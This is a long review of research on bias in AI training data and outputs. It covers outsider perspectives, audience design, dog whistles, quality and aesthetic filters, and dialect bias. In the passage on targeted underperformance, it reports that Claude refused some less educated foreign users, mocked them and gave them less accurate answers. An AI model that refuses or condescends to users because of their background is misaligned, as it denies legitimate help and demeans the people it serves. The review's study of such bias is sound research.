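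Text written by models could spread one describer's habits further. Ziems and colleagues note that Stanford's Alpaca model learned from instructions generated by GPT-3.5, and that developers increasingly use such data. If GPT-3.5 describes a group as outsiders do, a model trained on its output can reproduce the outsiders' view, and the original human authors become almost impossible to identify.

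### The reporter from somewhere else

Models can also take an outsider's position when nobody has asked them to play a member of any group. Wan, Chen and Chang (2025), in *InsideOut*, asked five models to write interviews between a journalist and a local person about the culture of the local person's country. There were 4,000 prompts, 400 for each of ten countries, with interviewees of different names, ages, genders and jobs. The prompts never gave the journalist's nationality. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then read each script and answered yes or no to whether the interviewer's language suggested someone from outside the interviewee's culture. The outsider rate for a country is

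100 × (scripts with a "yes") / (all scripts for that country)

The gap is the average outsider rate for the other nine countries minus the rate for the United States. For GPT-4o, that is 58.2 − 6.5 = 51.7 percentage points.

| Model | United States | China | India | Papua New Guinea | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 42.2% | 50.9% | 72.5% | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 15.7% | 48.9% | 39.5% | 94.0% | 38.9 |
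| Mistral (7 billion) | 4.7% | 46.4% | 20.6% | 85.0% | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 9.2% | 44.8% | 18.9% | 86.6% | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek (7 billion) | 21.0% | 51.6% | 47.7% | 79.2% | 39.2 |

Qwen and DeepSeek come from Chinese companies, but both wrote as outsiders far more often about China than about the United States. This suggests that a developer's nationality matters less than its model's training text, although prompts in Chinese might have given a different result. Words typical of the American scripts included "individualism" and "inclusion", while those for Papua New Guinea included "tribes", "headdresses" and "ceremonial". All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

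An outsider's stance can be reasonable. Some of the prompts described a correspondent reporting on cultures in a country, which could easily mean a foreigner, and a foreigner's basic questions may be exactly what readers abroad need. But the same prompts rarely produced a foreign correspondent in Ohio; the models wrote from an American point of view unless told otherwise.

Using a model as judge makes the exact percentages less certain. Two college students labelled 100 of GPT-4o's scripts as a check and agreed with each other moderately well (kappa 0.60). Agreement among the students and o4-mini together was 0.53. The second figure probably overstates the judge's reliability, because the researchers had picked o4-mini from seven candidates by comparing them with the same students' labels. The check also covered only ten scripts per country, and none by the other four models. Local reporters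 ask about tradition too, so if o4-mini tends to treat any such question as a sign of a foreigner, it will overcount outsiders in countries whose scripts often bring up tradition. Still, the judge would have to be wrong very often, and in opposite directions, to turn equal rates into 6.5% and 72.5%.

Wan and colleagues also tried to close the gap. Their best method for GPT-4o had the model criticise and rewrite each script up to three times. On a sample of 500 prompts, this cut the gap from 56.3 to 12.5 points, mainly by raising the outsider rate for the United States from 0% to 80.4%. The rate for Papua New Guinea also rose, from 80.9% to 97.8%. The reporter was now usually an outsider in both countries, which is more equal but no closer to how a journalist from Port Moresby would interview a neighbour.

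Giving GPT-4o passages from Wikipedia or Reddit about each culture didn't help, so the researchers doubt that the cause is a lack of knowledge. But outsiders may have written many of those passages, in which case the model was getting more of the same outside view.

### Tourist photographs and aid appeals

A photographer's position can be just as hard to see in the picture. In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) worked with 59 people from 19 countries to judge images from Google's Gemini. In the main test, small groups from eight countries looked at 312 pictures of scenes in their own countries, such as breakfasts and birthday parties. They saw stereotypes in nearly three quarters of the pictures and found about half of those demeaning. Ugandan participants found 60% of theirs demeaning. The pictures of Uganda showed only poor, rural places, even when the prompt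 named the capital, Kampala. One participant objected that a house "does not have to be a grass-thatched hut in 2025".

Participants suspected that Gemini had learned this view from tourists' photographs and from aid organisations' appeals, which often present people as victims. A picture of Congolese children in orderly rows reminded one British participant of such appeals, while a South African participant thought it reflected everyday life in rural Africa. The participants' explanation is plausible, but it is a guess based on how the pictures look. Testing it would require knowing where the training pictures of Uganda came from, which Google doesn't publish.

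Not all of the stereotypes come from outsiders. South Korean participants thought many of their pictures looked like Korean television dramas, which Koreans make. The Swiss group saw stereotypes in every picture of Switzerland but found none of them demeaning, because the country promotes the same idealised image to attract tourists.

### What in-group authorship does and doesn't guarantee

These cases make it harder to treat in-group authorship as a mark of quality, partly because insiders disagree. In the Nigerian group, a woman who still lived in Nigeria found one picture demeaning, but two men didn't. Average agreement (alpha) across all questions was 0.53 in the Pakistani group, 0.01 in the South Korean group and −0.06 in the Nigerian group. The groups were tiny, so the exact values mean little, but they are enough to show that one member's approval can't stand for everyone's.

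It also isn't always clear who counts as an insider. The French speakers in the Swiss group missed that Gemini had dressed a Swiss person in Bavarian lederhosen, but the group's only German speaker noticed. Kiden and colleagues also found that Irish people living abroad minded the many pints of Guinness more than those in Ireland did, because the pictures reminded them of remarks they had heard from foreigners. George, a British writer on British prints, was an insider by nationality but an outsider to the bawdy society that produced them. A record marked only "written by a member of the group" leaves out which group, and sometimes when and where.

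People can also demean their own group. The youngest South Korean participant objected that the pictures showed people with double eyelids, and thought this reinforced a harmful emphasis on looks within South Korea. An islander who owns a hotel might advertise her neighbours as simple, happy folk because guests like to read it. Checking that the author belongs to the group would not exclude her brochure, and a model could learn the same condescending portrayal from it as from a travel writer's work.

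Outsiders can also describe people well. The Yale cataloguers who rewrote George's entry on the race at Bath found more respectful words for Georgian invalids without being Georgian invalids themselves. Outsiders may also notice things that members take for granted, such as the habit of treating white people as the default. Wang and colleagues measured whose answers the models resembled, not how accurate the answers were, so a model that resembles outsiders isn't necessarily wrong about the group.

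If a member really wrote a text, at least one member was willing to describe the group that way. The text also gives the group some part in a conversation about itself, which was Alcoff's concern. Its author may still be wrong, atypical or unkind, and a thousand posts by one islander add very little to the first ten. A collection meant to represent islanders therefore needs many authors who differ from one another, and some record of who they are. Without that record, a reader has to guess who wrote each text, much like the raters who judged tweets differently once they knew the likely dialect.

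Who writes a text matters more when the model needs to learn about an experience than when it needs facts anyone can look up. Anyone can copy out an island's ferry timetable, but only islanders can give a first-hand account of being an islander who is turned down for jobs on the mainland.

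## Who the description is for

The same person can describe the same event differently to different audiences. Suppose a mainland employer turns an islander down for a job because of where she comes from. Her sister knows how mainland employers talk, so she can start with the insult when she tells her. She has to give an employment tribunal dates and exact words. If she writes for a foreign magazine, she first has to explain that islanders face this kind of trouble at all.

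### Audience design

The linguist Allan Bell, in *Language style as audience design* (1984), argued that people adjust their speech mainly to whoever is listening. Some of his evidence came from New Zealand newsreaders who alternated between two radio stations that shared studios. They consistently changed their style with the station, although the room and the task stayed the same. Bell also reanalysed another linguist's recordings of a travel agency assistant. When she talked to clients from lower occupational classes than her own, her pronunciation moved on average about 55% of the way from her usual level towards theirs.

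Bell sorts listeners into four roles. The addressee is the person the speaker is talking to. An auditor, like a third friend at the table, is part of the conversation but isn't the addressee. An overhearer is someone the speaker knows to be within earshot but outside the conversation, and an eavesdropper is someone whose presence the speaker doesn't know about. Bell proposes that each role has less influence on the speaker's style than the one before it, and that eavesdroppers have none. Most people who wrote forum posts in 2008 had no idea that anyone would train a model on their posts. In Bell's terms, the developers who later collected those posts were eavesdroppers.

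Bell's account is mainly about speech, where the speaker can often see who is listening. Writers and photographers usually can't, so it helps to distinguish three audiences:

- The intended audience is the people the maker wanted to reach.
- The assumed audience is the kind of person whose knowledge and attitudes the maker relies on.
- The actual audience is everyone who encounters the item.

The intended, assumed and actual audiences of a description can all differ. A national history textbook may be intended for every pupil in the country. If it includes the sentence "the islanders will give you a warm welcome", that sentence is addressed to pupils who are assumed not to be islanders. The actual audience includes the island's schoolchildren, who read about themselves as other people's hosts.

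Which audience matters also depends on the judgement being made. Rea's definition of pornography depends on a picture's intended audience, but whether a remark hurts anyone depends largely on who actually hears or reads it. For a language model, the audience it assumes may matter most. A model trained on many texts written for outsiders could learn to treat every reader as an outsider.

Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, similarly distinguished the gender of the person spoken about, the person spoken to and the speaker. They trained classifiers to guess each one from text alone, and tested them on sentences that crowd workers had rewritten to suit a particular gender in each role. A classifier trained only on the addressee's gender did no better than chance (49%), because it nearly always guessed a man. One trained on all three roles together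 reached 78%. A text can contain good evidence of whom it addresses, although sentences rewritten for this purpose probably contain more of it than ordinary conversation.

### What writers explain and what they take for granted

Writers reveal their assumed audience by what they explain. A food writer who mentions "injera, a spongy Ethiopian flatbread" but doesn't say what a bagel is expects readers who know bagels and don't know injera. To compare two terms across a corpus, one could calculate

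explanation rate = mentions that come with an explanation / all mentions

Suppose a newspaper's writers mention Easter and Eid 1,000 times each, and explain Easter in 2% of its mentions and Eid in 40%. These writers are assuming a reader who knows Christian festivals better than Muslim ones.

The rate is much weaker evidence of who wrote the articles. An islander who writes a hotel brochure explains local customs as carefully as any visitor would, because her guests don't know them. Treating explanations as a sign of an outside author would misclassify her. Children's book writers explain almost everything, so comparisons between terms are also fair only within one kind of text.

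There may be nothing wrong with the newspaper articles. If most readers don't know what Eid is, explaining it is a courtesy. The problem arises if a chatbot trained on such articles explains Eid to a Muslim user who asks for help with her Eid invitations.

### Dog whistles

A dog whistle is an expression that means one thing to the general public and another to people who know the code. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (*Making FETCH! Happen*, 2024) note that speakers often use dog whistles to express controversial political views while still being able to deny it, and that these expressions get past moderation filters. For example, most people take "globalist" to mean a supporter of free trade and international institutions, but some antisemites use it to mean a Jew.

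Suppose a politician says "The globalists have ruined this town" at a private meeting where everyone knows the code, and then to a chamber of commerce where nobody does. The first audience hears an attack on Jews and the second hears a complaint about trade, even though the speaker and the words are the same. On television the politician would send both messages at once, and the sentence would have no single meaning. This makes dog whistles harder to interpret than reclaimed slurs, whose meaning is often clear once we know who is speaking.

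Whether an expression is a dog whistle also depends on the speaker. An economist who writes "globalist" without knowing its coded meaning isn't using a dog whistle, even if some antisemitic reader takes it as one. Software therefore has at least three tasks: explaining the second meaning of a known expression, deciding whether a particular use is coded, and discovering new coded expressions.

Models are best at the first two. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremists' private vocabulary, describes earlier work by Mendelsohn and colleagues, who compiled a glossary of about 300 dog whistles and asked a language model for the hidden meanings. The model did better when the prompt defined the term "dog whistle". *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) tested whether models could tell if known dog whistles were being used in their coded sense. When GPT-4's answers from repeated runs were combined, 96.2%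 of the uses it labeled coded really were, though this measure, called precision, doesn't count the coded uses that a model misses. In a separate test, where the models had to find the dog whistle themselves, they often noticed correctly that a text contained one but picked out another provocative phrase instead.

Discovering new expressions is much harder. Sasse and colleagues tried existing systems on three large collections of social media posts, and none achieved meaningful results. Their own system did better by combining a language model with a searchable database of posts. The difficulty will remain as models learn more, because people can invent new codes after a model's training ends, and they have a reason to once moderators learn the old ones.

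The most recent test, *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), covers a related problem, coded language in Chinese customer reviews. The researchers gave five models a definition and some examples, then asked whether each review contained coded language. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance between missed codes and false alarms, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most codes but raised more false alarms. A coded complaint about a restaurant isn't a dog whistle, since it needn't carry a second message for the public. The models were also well short of the strongest ones available by late 2026, so it is still unclear how well those detect political dog whistles.

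### A quality filter for school pupils

Developers who filter training data for quality have to decide what the text should be good for, which usually means choosing a reader. The AI company Hugging Face made this choice unusually clear in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages it released in 2024. It had the language model Llama 3 70B score about 450,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with points for qualities such as relevance to a school curriculum. It set the level at primary and middle school to avoid favoring highly technical pages. It then trained a small classifier to imitate the scores, ran it on its full FineWeb collection, and kept the pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens.

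By these rules, a guide that explains the islands' tides to visitors should score higher than a forum thread in which islanders argue about the new ferry timetable. A pupil on the other side of the world could learn something from the guide but would hardly follow the thread, because the islanders don't explain things they all know. A filter that looks for teaching material could therefore favour descriptions written for outsiders over conversations among insiders, without measuring anything about islanders.

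This prediction is based on the scoring rules and would need testing. Deas and colleagues found a very low share of African-American English in FineWeb-Edu, which is consistent with the prediction, but a preference for formal writing would have the same effect.

There is still a good case for the filter. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did considerably better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on the unfiltered collection, and many people want a chatbot that can explain things. But most of those tests consist of exam questions, so they can't show whether the model has become worse at following a conversation between neighbours.

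### Whose taste an aesthetic score represents

Makers of image generators often use a score for beauty. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor uses a picture's CLIP embedding to give it a score from 1 to 10, which is meant to predict how much people would like it. About 1.2 billion of LAION-5B's English-captioned images scored at least 4.5. About 625,000 of those, or one in 1,900, scored at least 6.5, a common research cut-off for high quality. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected with this predictor.

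Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced whose ratings the predictor was trained on. About 60% of the training images came from an English-language photography contest, where members rated each other's entries between 2002 and 2012. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, and the 50 most active gave 87% of those ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining 6%, which were included mostly to train the predictor on pictures containing text. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone and chose between designs by looking at the results. He has said he weighted the three sets equally because this best suited his "subjective taste".

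The contest's scores also lost their context. Its members judged how good a picture was for a set theme, such as skyscapes, and pictures on themes like fear tended to score lower. The predictor treats all these scores as a general measure of how much people like a picture.

To see what the 6.5 cut-off does, Taylor and colleagues compared captions using pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log(share of high-scoring captions with the word / share of all captions with the word)

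A positive value means the word is more common among the high-scoring pictures. The value was positive for "woman" and "women", and negative for words for men and for LGBTQ+ people. The high-scoring set had 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", but only 20 with "lesbian" and 9 with "transgender". The results for race are harder to interpret because "white" is also a colour and captions seldom name white people's race.

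The researchers also scored 249,351 images of works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or African, Oceanian and ancient American art. Taylor and colleagues call this an imperial gaze, though they accept that a preference for flat, realistic pictures may explain part of it. That explanation seems stronger, because the Greek and Roman department had the lowest median score, and much of its collection is pottery and sculpture. But whatever its cause, a preference for realistic painting would exclude most of the art of some cultures.

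Taylor and colleagues also link the preference for pictures of women to the critic John Berger's claim that in Western art "the ideal spectator is always assumed to be male". The predictor's history makes such an assumed audience plausible, but the idea fits some of the results badly. Nudes were Berger's main example, yet only 3 of 1,923 nude paintings in another art collection scored 6.5 or higher. Contest photographers may simply have liked portraits, many of which show women.

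A second 2026 audit suggests that skin colour itself has little effect on the predictor's scores. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, took 210 photographs of real faces and lightened or darkened only the skin in small steps. The original usually scored about highest, and changes in either direction lowered the score. Changing the lightness of the background by the same amount lowered the score about as much, so the drops seem to come more from the editing than from the colour. In a test on 54 computer-generated faces, darker skin had appeared to raise scores quite strongly. The effect on real faces was 6.5 times smaller and in the opposite direction. Xu's test changes only lightness, so it doesn't show how the predictor scores other features that people associate with race, and it doesn't bear on the findings about women or non-Western art.

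### Picture descriptions written for different readers

Most captions in collections like LAION-5B come from alt text, the descriptions that screen readers use. Search engines also use them to identify what a picture shows, so some site owners write them to attract customers. Others leave whatever their software inserted, such as a file name.

A photograph of an islander mending a net could therefore have any of these descriptions:

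- "A woman in a yellow coat mends a fishing net on the harbour wall."
- "Cheap island holidays authentic fishing village ferry deals"
- "IMG_4032.jpg"

The first description would help a blind reader, the second is meant to reach tourists through search engines, and the third isn't for anyone. An image generator trained on many captions like the second could learn to associate island women with holidays.

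Even a description for blind readers depends on why the picture is on the page. In an article about fishing, the reader may want to know what kind of net it is. If the article is about the woman's campaign for the island council, her name matters more than her coat. Writers are usually advised to leave the description of a purely decorative picture empty so that the screen reader skips it. A picture without a description can't enter a collection of captioned images. A caption can be excellent for its intended reader but poor as training data, or the reverse.

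The mix of websites suggests that commercial captions are common. Taylor and colleagues found that 25 web domains, mainly online shops, stock photo agencies and website hosts, supplied about 36% of the 1.2 billion images. Filtering may raise the share of captions written for customers, because stock agencies, which write captions to help buyers find what they want, did best under the CLIP filter that Hong and colleagues studied. A caption such as "Our candidate at the harbour" would probably score worse than a list of visible objects, although voters might find it more useful.

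### When the user is the audience

A chatbot addresses its user, and developers can give the model information about that person. ChatGPT, for example, may store a user's name. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, tested whether the name changes the answers. The researchers took the first message of real conversations and had six models answer it repeatedly under different names. Another language model then compared the answers. The study covered two genders, four racial or ethnic groups and 66 common tasks.

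They found no significant difference in quality, such as accuracy or clarity, for any gender or race. To measure stereotypes, they counted how often the difference between two answers fitted a harmful stereotype. Because chatbots' answers vary by chance, they then subtracted how often the difference went the other way. For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% on a random sample of English messages. It was higher for open-ended tasks, and when users asked for a story it was above 2% for GPT-3.5 and below 1% for the other models. Rates were roughly 3 to 12 times higher before the models' final stage of training, in which developers reward preferred answers.

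One example was a request for five simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The model was more likely to suggest education projects to a user with a woman's name and engineering projects to one with a man's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference disappeared. A user who saw only her own answer could not have noticed the pattern.

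The study is large and uses real messages, but OpenAI was testing its own products on private data, so outsiders can't repeat it exactly. The model that compared the answers agreed well with human raters on gender and less well on race. Real users from different groups may also write differently and ask about different things, but the test changes only the name, so it can't detect how a model responds to those differences.

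Descriptions of the user produced larger effects. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. Multiple-choice questions suit this test because the correct answer is the same for every user. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English than with no biography. On science questions the drops were smaller, and GPT-4's was not significant for less educated users.

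Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The other two models rarely refused anyone. Reading through the refusals, the researchers judged about 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users condescending or mocking. In one, Claude told the user that the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", although it answered the same question correctly for others. Some replies imitated broken English, which is an extreme case of what Bell reports from earlier experiments, where listeners found it patronising when a speaker moved too far towards their way of talking.

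The biographies were artificial, and another model had written most of them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies caricature the people they describe. Few users introduce themselves before asking an exam question, but chatbots that remember earlier conversations can accumulate much the same information about them.

### Dialect as a sign of who is asking

Users more often reveal who they are through how they write. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, studied what models associate with African-American English. They adapted the matched-guise method, in which linguists play recordings of the same message in two dialects and ask listeners about the speaker. One dataset paired 2,019 tweets in African-American English with translations into standard American English, such as "they be feelin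 too real" with "they feel too real". The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of adjectives like "lazy" and "intelligent". Tweets that weren't translations of each other gave similar results.

Across 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the adjectives linked to the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that American psychologists had recorded since 1933. When the researchers asked the models directly about African Americans, the answers were much more positive. They then compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. The table gives the average favourability of the leading adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2.

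| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The words "African Americans" or similar | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only a text in the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The openly stated stereotypes improved significantly, while the change for dialect could be due to chance. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback. But it shows that a developer who tested only for open racism could have seen a large improvement and missed the bias about dialect.

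Hofmann and colleagues also invented trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African-American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African-American English and 22.8% with standard English. These figures measure how far dialect alone can shift a decision when a model has nothing sensible to base it on. They don't estimate real injustice, because no court works like this.

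The models in these experiments judged writers rather than answering them. The results are still relevant to how a model treats its audience, because the person reading a chatbot's answer also wrote the question. A model that associates a dialect with stupidity might explain less, or explain too much, to anyone who writes in that dialect.

Later studies have mostly repeated the finding about dialect, though the size of the effect varies a good deal. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate the same pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. They measured the gap between the two versions' ratings with Cohen's *d*, an effect size on which 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. When the models rated each tweet separately, the gap was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulateness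 but below 0.2 for determination. When the models were given both versions together, as they might be when ranking job applicants, the gaps mostly grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3.

Kondapally and colleagues report that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, and present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues. The two results are compatible because Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people and asked for a general opinion, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect next to an example of it. The label also increased bias mainly when tweets were compared side by side. When the tweets appeared separately, two of the three models were less biased with the label than without it.

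*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open models on judgements about tenants, neighbours and roommates, using 260 sentences in four kinds of English. Negative words were more probable after African-American English (*d* = 0.18) and Nigerian Pidgin (*d* = 0.12) than after standard American English. They were less probable after standard Nigerian English, so an association with Nigeria doesn't by itself explain the result for Pidgin.

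These effects are small, only modestly larger than those of a meaningless change such as whether a person likes red or blue. The result for Pidgin is also less clear because positive words became more probable too, and "loud" and "quiet" rose by almost the same amount, which suggests that the models were partly just unsure what to predict. A language model wrote the Pidgin sentences, although two Nigerian speakers checked them. The evidence for African-American English is more consistent, since negative words became more probable in nine of the ten models for neighbours and in all ten for roommates.

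Dialect doesn't always lead to worse service. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, both from 2025, to complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia. The models refused more often when the user said he was a Black man. When the request was in African-American English or Singaporean English, they almost never refused, and their answers were slightly closer to the original sentences. But those answers were also more negative, especially about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training makes models react to words for identities and not to dialect, much as a toxicity classifier can react to the word "gay". The study used only one wording for each dialect, though, and the one for African-American English began with "Yo", so the models may have been responding to a casual request for help as much as to a dialect.

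### Adapting to a reader without bias

Readers often want an answer suited to them. A ten-year-old and a nurse should get different explanations of diabetes. Eloundou and colleagues argue that a chatbot may be more useful on average if it adapts to users' likely backgrounds, but that nobody can reliably tell a person's background from a name.

One way to separate adaptation from bias is to imagine showing each reader both answers. The difference between the answers is adaptation if each reader would have good reason to keep their own. It is bias if one reader has good reason to want the other's answer, or if such differences, repeated across many users, are liable to lower a group's standing.

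The child and the nurse pass this test. So does a non-native speaker who wanted shorter sentences and got the same facts in them. The less educated users in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study fail it, because nobody has good reason to prefer a wrong answer or a refusal to a correct one.

The words "good reason" exclude a preference for flattery. A man who believes a false rumour may prefer an answer that confirms it to the correction another user received, but he has no good reason to prefer it.

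The condition about groups covers differences that leave no individual worse off. Suppose a chatbot writes stories about nurses for girls and stories about pilots for boys. Every child might like their story, and no single story does any harm. But across millions of children, both girls and boys would learn to expect women to be nurses rather than pilots.

A chatbot is sometimes right to adapt its answer to a person's group. Women's heart attack symptoms can differ from men's, so if a woman describes chest pain and gives her sex, the answer should take her sex into account. If the chatbot has only her first name, it can only guess her sex, and a wrong guess could be dangerous. It would do better to describe both patterns of symptoms or ask.

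People make such guesses too. Bell describes an experiment in which Thai speakers talked to two people who both spoke standard Thai, one of them ethnically Chinese. With the ethnically Chinese listener, the speakers' vowels became more Chinese. They had adapted to how they expected the listener to talk, and this took them further from how the listener actually talked. A chatbot that uses a user's name to interpret "ECE" makes the same kind of mistake, which it could avoid by asking which subject she means.

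## The argument for studying these relations, and the objections

Havens, Terras and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, argue that most research on bias in machine learning has concentrated on the internal relations of data, such as derogatory language or pornographic images, and should start from the external relations instead. The distinction between a text's internal and external relations comes from critical discourse analysis, which studies how language and power affect each other.

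They use "internal" broadly enough to include statistics calculated from the words, such as how close two words' embeddings are. Without that, their description of the field would be too strong, because a large part of it studies stereotyped associations. But their recommendation could be right whatever other researchers have done. It rests on four premises:

1. Whether an item does representational harm depends partly on its external relations.
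2. Models learn patterns that come from these relations, and a model can pass tests for open prejudice and still have learned them.
3. Researchers can measure the relations well enough to act on the results.
4. The benefit of measuring them is worth the cost.

If all four are true, researchers should put more effort into finding out whom the data describes, who described them and for whom.

### Premise 1: harm depends partly on external relations

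The sentence about the islanders showed that people can judge the same words differently when the speaker, audience or group changes, but it did not show what the harm consists of. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) offer an answer based on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that people do things by speaking, such as asking, promising and warning. They separate the words of "Can you pass the salt?" from the act, which is a request, and from the results. The listener might pass the salt, pass the pepper or pour the salt on the floor. A speaker could make the same request in different words, such as "This food needs salt!"

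Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as acts. Representational harm is a result of such acts, namely the further entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy, which gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others. They define the acts roughly as follows:

- Stereotyping presents the members of a group as alike and as different from other people, and treats the trait they supposedly share as a sign of real membership. "Gay men are not very masculine" implies that a masculine gay man is not quite a proper one.
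- Demeaning takes power or standing away from a group by setting it apart from others, without treating any trait as a sign of real membership. Their example is "Obviously bisexuals are messed up."
- Erasure denies or ignores differences that matter socially, as in "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing."

Using a slur is one of the 36 patterns listed under these headings. Some of the others sound like praise, such as calling a whole group brave in the face of adversity. But a sentence can mention a hierarchy without entrenching it. The paper's example is "Gay people may experience discrimination in their professional or social circles," which a crude word list could easily flag.

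The words don't always determine which act someone has performed, which can also depend on who is being described and who is speaking. Corvi and colleagues discuss "Sally is terrible at math", a sentence from FairPrism, a dataset of 5,000 prompts and AI responses labeled for stereotyping and demeaning. FairPrism treats the sentence as somewhat stereotyping because readers will take Sally for a woman. Corvi and colleagues disagree, because Sally could be a dog or a computer program, and even if she is a woman, the speaker may just be reporting her results. They also discuss a joke that uses "fruit" as a slur for gay men. Gay people have reclaimed the word and may use it to joke about themselves, but a language model has no identity, so its output can't be that kind of joke.

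The same theory supports an objection. Corvi and colleagues hold that a stereotyping output entrenches a hierarchy as soon as the system generates it, before it has changed anyone's mind. The speaker is also always a machine. The words of a model output may therefore mostly determine how it should be labelled, and labellers could largely ignore external relations. Corvi and colleagues designed their categories partly to make such labelling more consistent.

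This is a good objection for outputs, although a labeller may still need to know who Sally is. It is much weaker for training data, which all kinds of people wrote for many different readers. If a gay man's joke to his friends on a forum enters the data and a chatbot later repeats it to a stranger, the chatbot is doing something different with the same words. A developer who knows only that the joke was harmless on the forum can't conclude that it will be harmless from the chatbot, or the other way round.

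A second difficulty is that the theory applies to one utterance at a time. Corvi and colleagues say they focus on particular acts and would have to adapt their framework to deal with distributions. "A man is repairing a bicycle" performs none of their 36 acts, even if describers write "a Black man" whenever the man is Black. In such cases, support for the premise comes from comparing a collection with the people outside it.

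The premise also has to keep the word "partly", because images of child sexual abuse are harmful whatever their external relations.

### Premise 2: models learn these patterns and can still pass explicit tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, provide the best-known evidence that a model can pass tests for open prejudice and still favour some groups. (The journal version is *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025).) They first gave GPT-4 three existing tests. One checks whether a model will blame a particular group when the text doesn't say who was responsible. In 98% of cases, GPT-4 correctly answered that there was not enough information. The other two tests also found little or no bias.

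They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories and psychologists measure how quickly they do it. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so the adapted test counts choices instead. It gives the model two names or groups and a list of words, and the model has to write one of the two after each word. The score is

bias = (share of group A's words that fit A's stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit B's stereotype) − 1

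For example, GPT-4 had to write "girl" or "boy" after each of 14 school subjects. It gave "girl" to five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" to five sciences and two humanities. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A perfectly stereotyped answer scores 1, an even split scores 0, and a reversed stereotype scores below 0.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude 3, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found bias on 19, although the bias on sexual orientation favoured gay people. The larger models tended to have higher bias scores.

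They also asked the models to make decisions. In one task a model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop, though it rejected the statement that women are bad at managing people. It also tended to suggest the Black candidate for a secretary's job and the white candidate for an executive's. Across all the decision tasks, the models refused to answer only about 20% of the time.

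The bias was weaker when each prompt to GPT-4 concerned only one person. The model answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether a female student should study science, and 100% of the time when asked about the humanities. A developer who tested only single cases could therefore miss much of the bias that appears when a model has to choose between two people.

#### What the association test measures

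There are good reasons to doubt the association scores. Knowing a stereotype is different from acting on it, and a person who opposes sexism could produce the same list as GPT-4 by guessing what the test was about. Bai and colleagues accept part of this objection, saying they wouldn't necessarily want a model with no such associations, because it might be unable to recognise a stereotype. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), which adapts the same kind of test to study altruism, advises readers to interpret its scores as explicit associations between meanings, not as unconscious attitudes.

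Another problem is that the colour sense of "black" may account for part of the most striking result. GPT-4 wrote "black" after all eight unpleasant words on one list, such as "agony" and "tragic", and "white" after all eight pleasant ones. English speakers have long connected the colour black with gloom, as in "a black mood". When the test used African names instead, the bias was smaller but didn't disappear.

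Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, looked for an explanation inside the models. They compared models that had been through alignment, the training meant to make them behave acceptably, with versions that had not. The aligned models were less likely to represent race at an early stage of processing when the context was ambiguous, as it is when "black" could mean a colour. Sun and colleagues think that this fails to trigger the models' safety training, so alignment increases the bias in their answers. If so, the double meaning of "black" is a flaw in the test and also helps to produce the bias.

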